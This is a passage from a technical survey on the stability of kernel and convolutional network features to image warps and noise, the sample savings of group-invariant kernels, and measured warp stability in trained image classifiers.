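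Patch extraction would not be stable without the pooling before it. The value at offset c from the centre of a patch comes from different points of the image depending on whether the warp is applied before or after reading it. These points are at most |c| · ‖∇τ‖∞ apart, but near a sharp edge even a tiny gap can change the value from black to white. After averaging over a window of width σ, a gap of κσ‖∇τ‖∞ changes the values by at most a constant times κ‖∇τ‖∞ relative to the norm. The first layer needs the blur A₀ for the same reason.

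The constant C₂ comes from Mallat's shift term and equals 2^d‖∇h‖₁ in d dimensions, where h is the Gaussian averaging window. In two dimensions, ‖∇h‖₁ = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, so C₂ ≈ 5.0. If the last window is 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the features by at most (5.0/16)‖x‖ ≈ 0.31‖x‖. This bound is still loose, because the factor 2^d allows for warps that squeeze the image, which a shift does not do, and because only the slope of h in the direction of the shift matters. Removing both sources of slack lowers the bound to about 0.05‖x‖.

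For C₁, by contrast, carrying the proof's estimates through for κ = 1 in the plane gives about 9,000. For a 5% enlargement and four layers, the deformation term would be 9,000 × 5 × 0.05 = 2,250 times ‖x‖, far above the trivial limit of about 2‖x‖. The best possible C₁ may be far smaller, but nobody has computed it. As with Mallat's theorem, the bound is useful for how it scales.

### Small patches and many layers

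C₁ grows as κ^(d+1), which is κ³ for images. In the proof, part of the error is an integral over a disc of radius 2κ. The disc's area grows as κ², and the integrand grows as κ.

Smaller patches require more layers to reach the same final window, because each layer can enlarge the window only by about a factor of κ without skipping parts of the image. To go from a window of 1 pixel to one of 16 pixels, κⁿ must be about 16:

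| Relative patch size κ | Layers n | κ³(1 + n) | κ(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 192 | 12 |
| 16 | 1 | 8,192 | 32 |

Based on the third column, Bietti and Mairal advise using the smallest possible patches and as many layers as necessary. They note that this advice is consistent with the 3 × 3 filters of modern networks.

The cube exaggerates the advantage, however. Let L_c be a shift by the offset c, and split the commutator in two:

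[L_c A, L_τ] = L_c [A, L_τ] + [L_c, L_τ] A.

The first part does not depend on κ, because a shift preserves the norm. The second compares pooled values at points at most κσ‖∇τ‖∞ apart, and the argument used for the shift term bounds it by C₂κ‖∇τ‖∞. So C₁ need not grow faster than κ, which gives the last column of the table. Four layers of small patches are then only slightly better than two layers of larger ones, and the part without κ is smaller with fewer layers. The theorem therefore only weakly supports small patches, although larger patches were less stable in measurements on handwritten digits.

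### Compared with Mallat's bound

Both theorems assume ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, and both bounds include a factor for depth and a shift term that shrinks as the last window widens. The bound in Theorem 7 has no logarithm or bending term, so the theorem requires only one continuous derivative of τ, where Mallat's requires two. It also holds for many kernels and any anchors, while Mallat's proof depends on the exact shape of the wavelets.

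In exchange, Theorem 7 limits how fine the detail in the image can be, whereas Mallat's bound holds for all frequencies at once. The blur A₀ removes frequencies above roughly 1/σ₀, and a smaller σ₀ means more layers before the windows reach their final size. The number of layers grows only as log(1/σ₀), so the kernel bound grows much more slowly than the inherited bounds of Wiatowski and Bölcskei, which grow in proportion to 1/σ₀. If the finest detail becomes about 1,000 times finer, an inherited bound grows by a factor of 1,000. A kernel network with κ = 2 needs ten more layers, so if it had four before, the factor 1 + n in its bound triples.

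Mallat's proof controls all scales together with Cotlar's lemma, but here a nonlinear mapping separates one scale from the next, and the lemma does not apply. Bietti and Mairal also doubt that a fixed kernel architecture could do without any limit. Its RKHS contains networks whose first filter is a high-frequency cosine on a large patch, and such a filter is unstable for the same reason as the Fourier modulus. If g is one of these networks, the reproducing property gives

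‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≥ |g(L_τ x) − g(x)| / ‖g‖,

so the representation inherits some of the instability of every function in its RKHS. A space rich enough to contain many networks contains bad ones too.

A weaker guarantee holds under much milder restrictions on the image. According to *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, even a logarithmic penalty on high frequencies ensures that the change in every nonexpansive representation tends to zero with the warp at a common rate. That rate need not be proportional to the size of the warp.

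The scattering transform also preserves the norm of the image, while pooling reduces the norm of the kernel features. Bietti and Mairal show that the features' norm is at least that of the image after all the blurs A₀, …, Aₙ. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, which blurring affects least, so the features cannot satisfy the theorem simply by being close to zero.

### From features to labels

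Let f be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, and suppose that f belongs to the RKHS. The label can switch to that other class only if f drops to zero. The reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

As long as the right-hand side is below f(x), the predicted class still scores higher than the other class. If this holds against every other class, the predicted label does not change.

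For additive noise r, the features move by at most ‖r‖₂, because Φ is nonexpansive. For a warp, Theorem 7 supplies the limit. The label is therefore safe if

f(x)/‖f‖ > ‖r‖₂  (noise),

f(x)/‖f‖ > ( C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖∞ ) · ‖x‖  (warps).

The same ratio appears on the left both times, so a predictor with a small norm and a large margin is robust to both noise and warps, even though they look very different in pixel space.

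A CIFAR-sized image with all values about 0.5 has ‖x‖ of about 28. Noise of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7, so f(x)/‖f‖ must exceed 1.7 to guarantee robustness to it. For a one-pixel shift with σₙ = 16, the ratio must exceed 8.7 using the theorem's constant, or 1.4 using the sharper constant for pure shifts. The ratio cannot exceed ‖x‖, about 28, because |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x)‖.

The conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers the worst case, in which a warp moves the features in the direction that changes the output of f most. An actual warp may move them in a direction that barely changes the output, so a network with a very large norm can still be stable on a particular image.

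### The norm of a network

To apply this argument to a convolutional network, one needs the network to lie in the RKHS and some limit on its norm. Suppose that a neuron with filter g computes ‖z‖ s(⟨g, z⟩/‖z‖) from a patch z, with s(u) = Σ aⱼuʲ and q(u) = Σ bⱼuʲ. The neuron then belongs to the RKHS of the patch kernel, and its squared norm is at most

C²(‖g‖²) = Σ (aⱼ²/bⱼ) ‖g‖^(2j),

provided this sum is finite. Stacking layers with filters W₁, …, Wₙ and final weights w gives

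‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² · C²( ‖Wₙ‖² · C²( ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² · … C²(‖W₁‖²) … ) ).

For the first layer, ‖W₁‖² is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the patch. For later layers, ‖W_k‖ is based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

The nesting makes this bound very sensitive to the layer norms. With s(u) = q(u) = e^(u−1), C²(t) is also e^(t−1). The nested expression then stays at 1 at any depth if every layer norm equals 1, but if every squared layer norm equals 2, it is 2.7 after one layer, 84 after two and about 10⁷³ after three.

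Most networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, u), which has a corner at zero and therefore no power series. These networks lie outside the RKHS, although smoothed versions lie inside it. For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal prove a separate bound that replaces ‖f‖ with the product of spectral norms ‖w‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖. This product grows much more slowly, since three layers, each with a squared norm of 2, multiply it by only 2.8.

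Ordinary training does little to keep the RKHS norm ‖f‖ of a convolutional network small, because gradient descent on the loss does not penalise it and no one can compute it exactly. Adversarial examples suggest that the norm is large. If noise with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 takes f from +5 to −5, then ‖f‖ must be at least 10/1.7, or about 5.9. CKNs avoid the problem because their predictor is f(x) = ⟨w, ψ(x)⟩ with features ψ(x) that satisfy the theorem, so ‖f‖ is at most ‖w‖. The usual penalty on the size of the last layer's weights then controls stability directly.

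### Training with the norm as a penalty

In *On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and Mairal (2018) tried to control the RKHS norm in ordinary ReLU networks by penalising upper or lower bounds on it. These networks are not in the RKHS, so the theory is only a guide.

The upper bounds use the layers' spectral norms. One way to control these norms is to reduce any that exceed a fixed limit after each training step. The lower bounds use the fact that f cannot change by more than ‖f‖ times the movement of the features. The largest change in f under noise of norm 1 and the largest gradient of f are therefore both lower bounds on ‖f‖. Theorem 7 gives another lower bound, based on warps. If a set of warps moves the features by at most ρ, they change f by at most ρ‖f‖. To use this bound as a penalty, the researchers drew 32 random warps of each digit and kept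 the most harmful.

They tested the penalties on small training sets. The table gives a VGG network's accuracy on MNIST test digits after training on 300 or 1,000 digits. VGG is a standard convolutional design, and weight decay is the ordinary penalty on squared weights.

| Training | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.32% | 94.08% |
| Weight decay, with randomly warped digits added | 92.41% | 95.64% |
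| Noise penalty | 94.17% | 96.99% |
| Warp penalty | 94.42% | 97.13% |
| Noise and warp penalties | 95.23% | 97.66% |

The noise penalty, which involves no warps, helped more than adding warped digits to the training set, as one would expect if a single norm controls both kinds of stability. The two penalties together did better than either alone across ten random choices of training digits. Bietti and colleagues suggest that combining them approximates the norm more closely. They chose the settings using 10,000 further labelled digits, which someone with only 300 would not have. When they used 1,000 further digits instead, the combination still reached 95.15%.

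A VGG network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation reached 58.56% accuracy with weight decay, 63.81% with a limit on spectral norms, and 64.50% with that limit plus PGD training. The penalties also helped recognise related proteins from about 100 training sequences per task.

All these figures are for unmodified test data, so they show better learning from few examples but not resistance to an attacker. To test resistance, Bietti and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with noise computed by 40 steps of PGD. Among networks with high ordinary accuracy, those trained with PGD were the most robust. The explicit noise penalty sometimes worked better against large perturbations, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. They did not test a warp attack.

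One result counts against the RKHS norm as an explanation of robustness. As PGD training allowed larger perturbations, the measured change of f under noise fell, but the product of spectral norms rose. The other penalties mostly lowered both. Bietti and colleagues suspect that PGD training produces a function that is flat in small balls around the training images but steep between them. Such a function may have a large RKHS norm and still change little under noise near the training data.

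A small norm also helps on images outside the training set. For two classes, Bietti and colleagues bound the share of new images on which noise of size ε can cause an error. With high probability, this share is at most the share of training images with a margin below ε‖f‖ + γ, plus terms that shrink as the number N of training images grows. The main such term is proportional to ‖f‖/(γ√N), where γ can be any positive number. Replacing ε with the warp limit from Theorem 7 extends the argument to warps. *Framing RNN as a kernel method* (2021) extends the norm argument to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and also finds the norm hard to compute.

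### The neural tangent kernel

Theorem 7 covers the kernel of an extremely wide ReLU network with random filters, where only the last layer is trained. Training all layers leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). When a network is wide enough, each weight barely changes during training, and the network behaves like a linear predictor whose features are the derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to every weight. As the width grows, the inner product of these features tends to a fixed function, which is the NTK.

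Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, show that the NTK is less stable. For a network with two layers, it is

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ ( c · q₀(c) + q₁(c) ),  with q₀(c) = 1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle between x and x′ and c is its cosine. The term q₁ comes from the last layer and satisfies the slope condition. The term q₀ comes from the first layer, and its slope at c = 1 is infinite. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input changes sign, and for two images at an angle θ, a share θ/π of random neurons are on opposite sides of the jump. The features that belong to q₀ are then √(2θ/π) apart. For images of norm 1 at an angle of 0.01 radians, this is 0.08, or eight times the distance between the images. At 0.0001 radians it is eighty times that distance, so no constant can bound the ratio.

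For convolutional networks, this square root carries over to the warp bound:

‖Φₙ(L_τ x) − Φₙ(x)‖ ≤ ( C n^(7/4) ‖∇τ‖∞^(1/2) + C′ n² ‖∇τ‖∞ + C″ √(n+1) ‖τ‖∞/σₙ ) · ‖x‖,

where C and C′ grow with the relative patch size. Making the deformation size 100 times smaller makes the first term only 10 times smaller. The dependence on depth is worse too, partly because the features themselves can be up to √(n+1) times as long as the image.

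The lower stability comes with a larger RKHS. For inputs of norm 1 in p dimensions, an even function (one with f(−x) = f(x)) belongs to the RKHS of the two-layer NTK if it has about p/2 bounded derivatives. The kernel for training only the last layer requires one more derivative. Training all layers can therefore produce sharper distinctions, which may help when data is plentiful and hurt when it is scarce. Smooth activations remove the square root, at least in two-layer networks. With the softplus activation, log(1 + eᵘ), distances between inputs of norm 1 grow by a factor of at most about 1.75.

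It is unclear how much of this applies to networks used in practice. Their early layers learn filters suited to the data, which cannot happen if the weights barely move. Bietti and Mairal also point out that a network of finite width is not in the RKHS of the limiting kernel, so it may be less stable than the bound implies.

### Building in rotations

Theorem 7 is as poorly suited to rotations as Mallat's theorem is. Bietti and Mairal handle rotations by defining the layers on a group G of transformations instead of on the plane.

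For shifts and rotations together, an element of G is a pair (u, η) of a position and an angle. The image becomes a function on G that takes the same value at every angle, x(u, η) = x(u). The patch at an element g consists of the values x(gv) for all v in a small set around the identity, so the network in effect takes patches at every position, turned to every angle. If a transformation g₀ acts on the image, x(g) becomes x(g₀⁻¹g), and the new patch at g is the old patch at g₀⁻¹g, so patch extraction is equivariant. Pooling is equivariant by the same calculation, and kernel mapping is equivariant because it acts on each element separately.

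The inner layers pool over positions only, which gives stability to warps, and a last step averages over all angles. Rotating the image then rotates the final feature map and leaves it otherwise unchanged. If the classifier's last weights w depend only on the distance from the centre of rotation, rotating the image cannot change its score at all. For a rotation by any angle combined with a small warp τ, the score changes by at most

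‖w‖ · ( C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σₙ)‖τ‖∞ ) · ‖x‖,

so the rotation adds nothing to the bound. The original statement, Theorem 10, puts this limit on the averaged feature map itself, without a condition on w. That cannot be right as written, because a bright spot to the right of the centre still moves to the top under a quarter turn. The proof overlooks this movement, and the condition on w repairs it.

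The construction also works when the rotations are replaced by any other compact group of transformations, though the constants may be larger. On a square pixel grid, only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are exact. Averaging an existing kernel over the group also gives exact invariance, and it reduces the number of training examples the predictor needs.

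## How many examples an invariant kernel saves

For a finite group G with |G| members, the group-averaged kernel is

K_G(x, x′) = (1/|G|) Σ K(x, g·x′),

where the sum runs over all g in G. For a continuous group, an integral with equal weights replaces the sum. The construction starts from a kernel whose value stays the same when both inputs undergo the same transformation, K(g·x, g·x′) = K(x, x′). Kernels that depend only on x · x′ have this property for shifts, permutations and rotations, and multilayer convolutional kernels have it for shifts. For other kernels, Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Kernels*, average over the transformations of each input separately.

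Take any h in G. Then

K_G(h·x, x′) = (1/|G|) Σ K(h·x, g·x′) = (1/|G|) Σ K(x, h⁻¹g·x′) = K_G(x, x′),

because h⁻¹g runs through every member of the group once as g does. A trained predictor f(x) = Σ aᵢ K_G(x, xᵢ) therefore satisfies f(h·x) = f(x) exactly, whatever the training data and the weights aᵢ. An attacker who can only apply transformations from the group gains nothing.

### A vector of length three

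Let G be the three cyclic shifts of a vector with three entries, and let K(x, x′) = (x · x′)². The shifts of x = (2, 1, 0) are x itself, (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and their inner products with x are 5, 2 and 2. The ordinary kernel K gives x a similarity of 25 to itself and 4 to each of the other two. The averaged kernel gives x a similarity of (25 + 4 + 4)/3 = 11 to all three.

Now let the label be the sign of f(x′) = K_G(x′, x) − 12. The value of f is −1 at all three shifts of x and about +2.4 at (2, 1.5, 0), so adding 0.5 to one entry of x flips the label. Exact invariance makes f constant on each orbit but does not limit how fast f changes between orbits.

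Averaging can also give identical features to orbits that a classifier should distinguish. The mirror image (0, 1, 2) is not a shift of x, but its averaged similarity to x is (1 + 16 + 16)/3 = 11, the same as x's averaged similarity to itself, so the two have identical features. With cubes in place of squares, x's similarity to itself is 47 and its similarity to the mirror image is 43, so the features differ. Even when the features differ, shift invariance can shrink the margin between classes.

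Averaging helps against an attacker who combines a group transformation with noise. The features of K_G are the average of Φ(g·x) over the group. If Φ is nonexpansive and the transformations preserve distances, this average is also nonexpansive. The features of an image g·x + r therefore differ from those of x by at most ‖r‖₂, the same bound as for noise alone. This guarantee covers only transformations in the group, so a kernel averaged over cyclic shifts has no such guarantee against the realistic one-pixel shifts of Shifman and Weiss.

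### Fewer functions to choose from

Learning an invariant function also takes fewer training examples with an invariant kernel. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) quantifies the reduction for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. The labels are f*(x) plus noise, where the true function f* is invariant to a group G of permutations of the d coordinates. The paper studies kernel ridge regression, which picks the function f that minimises the average squared error on n examples plus λ‖f‖². Its theorem bounds the risk, which is the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over the sphere.

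Any function on the sphere is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are polynomials that play the role of sines and cosines. The two kernels can approximate an invariant f* equally well, but K_G uses only the invariant harmonics, so there are fewer coefficients to estimate from the data and noise causes less error. On a circle with left–right mirror symmetry, for example, either the sine or the cosine is invariant at each frequency above zero, but not both, which halves the number of coefficients.

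In general, the share of harmonics of degree k that survive is

γ(k) = (1/|G|) Σ E[ P_k((g·x) · x) ],

where P_k is a Legendre polynomial with P_k(1) = 1, and E is the average over the sphere. The identity contributes exactly 1 to the sum. For every other g, P_k oscillates faster and faster as k grows, and its average fades to zero. The share therefore tends to 1/|G|, at a speed that depends on the group:

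| Group acting on d coordinates | Size | Bound on the other terms at degree k |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shifts | d | k^(6 − d/2) |
| Separate cyclic shifts in blocks of s | s^(d/s) | k^(1 − s/2) |
| All permutations | d! | 1/k |

Swapping two coordinates out of many barely changes most vectors, so (g·x) · x stays near 1 and the term decays slowly. A cyclic shift moves every coordinate, so its term usually decays faster.

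The theorem needs two numbers to describe smoothness. The first, α > 1, measures how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, and kernels with smoother functions have a larger α. The second, r, measures how smooth f* is relative to the kernel, with r = 1/2 if f* belongs to the RKHS. For r above (α − 1)/(2α), bounded noise variance and large enough n,

risk ≤ C · (ν/n)^p,  with p = 2αr/(2αr + 1).

The ordinary kernel satisfies the same bound with ν = 1. For the invariant kernel, ν is the largest surviving share above a degree that rises with n. As n grows, ν falls towards 1/|G|, so the invariant kernel can reach the same bound as the ordinary kernel with up to |G| times fewer examples. With 12 cyclic shifts and p = 1/2, the bound on the risk falls by a factor of up to √12, or about 3.5.

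The saving may appear only with many training examples. In a synthetic test with 12 coordinates, Bietti and colleagues compared shifts within blocks of two (a group of 64 transformations) with shifts within blocks of six (a group of 36). The improvement took more examples to appear for the larger group, as expected from the table.

### Small deformations as permutations

Small warps do not form a group, so Bietti and colleagues also average over sets of permutations that need not be closed under composition. Each set must contain the inverse of every member, and the average may weight members differently. The resulting predictors are smoother along these permutations but not exactly invariant to them.

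Their model of small deformations, for a row of d pixels that wraps around, is the set of permutations σ with

|σ(u) − σ(u′) − (u − u′)| ≤ ε |u − u′|

for all positions u and u′. The left-hand side is the difference between two displacements, so ε corresponds to the deformation size ‖∇τ‖∞. With ε = 0, the set contains only shifts. The first case they study beyond shifts is ε = 2, which allows neighbouring pixels to swap places. This set has at least about 1.714^d members, or some 30 million for a row of 32 pixels, compared with 32 shifts.

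The saving is still exponential in d, but smaller than the size of the set. One reason is that the bound now contains ν^(1/α) in place of ν. If ν is 1/10,000, the saving is a factor of nearly 10,000 for a kernel with α close to 1, but only 100 for α = 2. The assumption on the target is also stronger than "small deformations preserve the label", because f* must be a smoothed function of the kind this averaging produces.

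This is a rough model of warps. A deformation size of 2 is four times the limit in Mallat's theorem and in Theorem 7 of Bietti and Mairal. Permutations also preserve the norm of an image, unlike enlargements. Bietti and colleagues describe the set as closer to local shuffling of pixels than to local distortion. The result gives an idea of how many examples a large set of transformations could save, but it doesn't apply to the warps in those two theorems.

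### The curse of dimensionality

If f* is only Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, the exponent p is about 2/(d + 1). Halving the risk bound then takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as many examples, a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension d. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, that factor has 463 digits. Invariance to the 32 × 32 cyclic shifts reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor of 1,024. A larger group reduces it more, but the exponent stays the same, so each further halving still multiplies the number of examples by the same factor as before.

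Bietti and colleagues prove that their rate, including the factor |G|, is asymptotically the best possible under their assumptions, so a better algorithm cannot remove the problem. Learning from a realistic number of images must therefore rely on further structure in the target, such as dependence on small patches.

### When the dimension grows with the data

The |G|-fold saving applies when the dimension d is fixed and the number of examples n grows without limit. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) studies the case where d also grows and n is roughly a power of d. This case is arguably more realistic, since MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 training digits, has n ≈ d^1.65.

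Their inputs are uniform on a sphere or on the corners of a cube, and f* can be essentially any invariant function. The group has degeneracy a if the share of invariant polynomials at each fixed degree, from a upwards, shrinks like 1/d^a. For a ≤ 1, and under technical conditions on the kernel, learning the part of f* up to degree ℓ takes

n ≫ d^ℓ  with the ordinary kernel,

n ≫ d^(ℓ−a)  with the invariant one.

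Cyclic shifts have a = 1, in one dimension or two. At d = 784, learning the quadratic part of the target then takes 784 examples instead of 615,000, ignoring constants. For a square image with only horizontal shifts, a is 1/2 and the number of examples falls by a factor of √d.

The saving can differ from the size of the group. For signals built from d Fourier coefficients, the group of continuous shifts is infinite, but an invariant kernel reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d. In a test on digits with random cyclic shifts, the kernel averaged over all 784 shifts needed far fewer examples than the ordinary kernel to reach the same error.

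Mei and colleagues also compare two other ways to use a known symmetry. The first is to add every transformed copy of every example and then run ordinary kernel ridge regression. This gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel but takes more computation. The equivalence requires copies for every member of a finite group, so it is not guaranteed for the random rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues added when training networks. The second is to train an ordinary kernel and then average its predictions over the group. This also gives exact invariance but saves almost no examples, because averaging cannot supply the cubic part of the target if there were too few data to learn it. Averaging can therefore make a predictor perfectly robust to the group without making it more accurate.

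### Continuous groups

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, allow the inputs to lie on any smooth, compact manifold M without a boundary, and G to be any compact Lie group acting smoothly on it. Treating each orbit as a single point turns M into the quotient space M/G. Let q be its dimension. If f* is invariant and has s square-integrable derivatives, with s > q/2, then the best achievable risk is proportional to

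( σ² · vol(M/G) / n )^(s/(s + q/2)),

where σ² is the noise variance and vol is volume. A finite group divides the volume by |G|, which again makes n examples worth n · |G|.

A continuous group can also lower the dimension. If temperature on a globe depends only on latitude, for example, invariance to rotations about the axis reduces q from 2 to 1. For s = 2, the rate then improves from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5), so cutting the risk by a factor of 100 takes 316 times as many examples instead of 1,000. For images this gain is slight, because rotation removes only one dimension out of thousands.

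The exponent always exceeds 1/2, but it avoids the curse of dimensionality only by assuming a very smooth target. In 3,072 dimensions, s > q/2 requires more than 1,536 derivatives. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also cover rougher targets, and with a single derivative the exponent falls to 2/(q + 2).

### The cost of exact invariance

Training with an ordinary kernel on an invariant target does not make the predictor invariant. After training on the single example (2, 1, 0), kernel ridge regression with K(x, x′) = (x · x′)² returns a multiple of (x · (2, 1, 0))², which is 25 at that vector and 4 at its other cyclic shifts. More data reduce such gaps, but label noise keeps them from closing. In *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for a ten-dimensional function that does not depend on the sign of any coordinate, where the trained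 predictor still changed when they flipped signs.

The averaged kernel solves this but needs about n² · |G| evaluations. This is feasible for the 1,024 shifts of a small image but not for the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations of 20 objects. Averaging over a random sample of permutations gives only approximate invariance.

Soleymani and colleagues avoid the sum with a method they call spectral averaging. It expands the predictor in the natural waves of the manifold and estimates each coefficient by averaging the product of the label and the wave over the training set. It then drops the high frequencies and replaces the remaining coefficients with the nearest ones that satisfy the symmetry. On a circle with symmetry under quarter turns, this last step keeps the coefficients at frequencies 0, 4, 8 and so on and sets the rest to zero.

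The method only has to check a set of generators, which are transformations whose products give the whole group. Every finite group G has a generating set of at most log₂|G| elements. Two generators are enough for all permutations of any number of objects. One swaps the first two objects, and the other shifts every object along by one place and moves the last to the front. The running time is polynomial in n and log|G| if the program can evaluate the waves and their transformed versions efficiently.

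The risk bound is n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where d is the dimension of the manifold, which is the same rate as for ordinary kernel ridge regression. So Soleymani and colleagues obtain exact invariance without worsening the rate, but they don't get the |G|-fold saving, and they left open whether a polynomial-time method could have both. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, September 2026) extends the approach to infinite groups. Its algorithm draws a small random set of transformations and enforces invariance under them, which with high probability enforces it under the whole group. The running time no longer depends on the group's size, though the algorithm needs a way to draw uniformly from the group. A second algorithm finds an unknown symmetry group from data when that group is a large enough part of a known finite group.

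### Kernels whose rank stops growing

For some groups, the averaged kernel is quick to compute because it needs only a few features. The rank of a kernel is the smallest number of features that reproduces it. For vectors of length 1,000, the polynomial kernel (1 + x · x′)² has rank 501,501, one for each monomial of degree at most 2. If the order of the entries doesn't matter, four features are enough at any length: 1, Σxᵢ, Σxᵢ² and the sum of all products xᵢxⱼ with i < j.

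For permutation-invariant kernels of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank is at most 2, 4, 7 and 12, however long the vectors are. Díaz and colleagues call this rank stabilisation. Once a small fixed matrix of coefficients is known, evaluating such a kernel takes time proportional to the length of the vectors, but finding that matrix may be hard. Similar limits hold for graphs and point clouds. The same features let a predictor trained on short vectors work on longer ones.

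Images do not benefit in this way because a cyclic shift group has only as many members as the image has pixels, too few to offset the growth in the number of monomials. By the formula of Díaz and colleagues, a shift-invariant kernel of degree 2 can need 483 features for a 31 × 31 grey image and 1,863 for a 61 × 61 one. Making the kernel invariant to all permutations of the pixels would stabilise the rank, but it would also discard their spatial arrangement.

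### Average error and the worst case

The sample-complexity theorems bound an average over random inputs, while an attacker chooses the input. For transformations in the group, the two coincide. If the predictor f and the target f* are both exactly invariant, the error f(g·x) − f*(g·x) is the same for every g, so

E[ max over g of (f(g·x) − f*(g·x))² ] = E[ (f(x) − f*(x))² ].

When the predictor is exactly invariant, a bound on its average error also bounds its error after the worst transformation in the group, averaged over inputs. Otherwise the two errors can differ greatly, as Engstrom and colleagues showed for rotations and shifts using random and grid searches.

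A small average error gives little protection against perturbations that move an input off its orbit. Suppose a predictor on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions is wrong on 1% of inputs, and these form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions almost all of the sphere lies close to its equator, so the edge of this cap is only 0.042 above the equator. An attacker who can move an input by 6% of its norm can push more than 80% of all inputs into the cap, and 6% is about the relative size of 8/255 noise on a mid-grey CIFAR-sized image.

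A bound that covers every input at once would follow from the RKHS norm of the error, since

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ‖f − f*‖ · √K_G(x, x).

But the theorems bound the average squared error instead, and that can be tiny while the RKHS norm is large.

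## Measurements of warp stability in trained networks

Bruna and Mallat suggested that ordinary networks learn to be stable to warps, and that this stability helps them classify images. To test this idea, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) measured how far a network's output moves under typical warps in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. Adversarial attacks cannot test it because they look for the single most harmful warp.

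### Drawing a typical warp

Petrini and colleagues drew warps from a maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one for a given average of ‖∇τ‖² over the image. If the image has sides of length 1, the horizontal displacement at the point (u₁, u₂) is

τ₁(u) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu₁) sin(jπu₂),

where the sum runs over positive whole numbers with i² + j² ≤ c². Each Cᵢⱼ is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement has the same form. The sines are zero at the frame, so the border stays where it is. T sets the size of the warp and c sets how fine its ripples can be.

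The main results use c = 3, which allows four waves in each direction, so eight random numbers define a warp. T is large enough to move pixels by about one pixel. With much smaller warps, the results depend on how the program interpolates between pixels. For a 32 × 32 image, this means T ≈ 0.0019 and a root-mean-square ∇τ of about 0.19. The theorems limit the largest value of ∇τ, which can be considerably higher.

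### Warps compared with noise

For a network with output f(x), the relative stability is

R_f = median ‖f(L_τ x) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

The noise η points in a random direction, and its norm equals the average size of the pixel change caused by the warps. The warped and noisy images are therefore about equally far from the original in ℓ2 distance, and R_f = 1 means that the network responds equally to both.

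The ratio matters because training can make a network more sensitive to every kind of change, so its response to warps alone would not show whether it treats them differently from other changes. To separate the responses to warps and noise, Petrini and colleagues also write R_f = D_f/G_f, where D_f is the squared response to warps and G_f the squared response to noise, each divided by the typical squared distance between the outputs for two different test images.

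Before training, R_f was close to 1 on all the datasets tested. This is consistent with Theorem 7, which limits how fast the features can change as a warp grows but does not compare warps with noise. After training, R_f was mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of strong convolutional networks, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training without the usual random shifts and flips of the images made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed about 1,000 training images before R_f began to fall.

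Weaker designs did not improve in this way. In a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, R_f rose above 1 during training. In LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, R_f fell only to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

### Fifteen architectures

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error followed

error ≈ 0.2 · √R_f.

R_f is a ratio of squared distances, so its square root is a ratio of distances. At R_f = 0.01, a warp moves the output a tenth as far as noise does, and the formula gives an error of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. At R_f = 0.04 it gives 4%, so a network with a quarter of the R_f has half the predicted error. At R_f = 1 the formula gives 20%, but an untrained network with R_f near 1 is wrong about 90% of the time on ten classes, so the formula describes only trained networks.

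The table gives the correlation between test error and each measure, using logarithms.

| Dataset | Warps alone, D_f | Noise alone, G_f | Ratio, R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

Petrini and colleagues conclude that stability to warps alone does not correlate strongly with performance. That fits CIFAR-10 but is too strong for the other datasets. The ratio correlates with performance clearly better than warp stability alone on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, only slightly better on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and worse on SVHN. The 15 architectures are variants of six designs, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent designs would.

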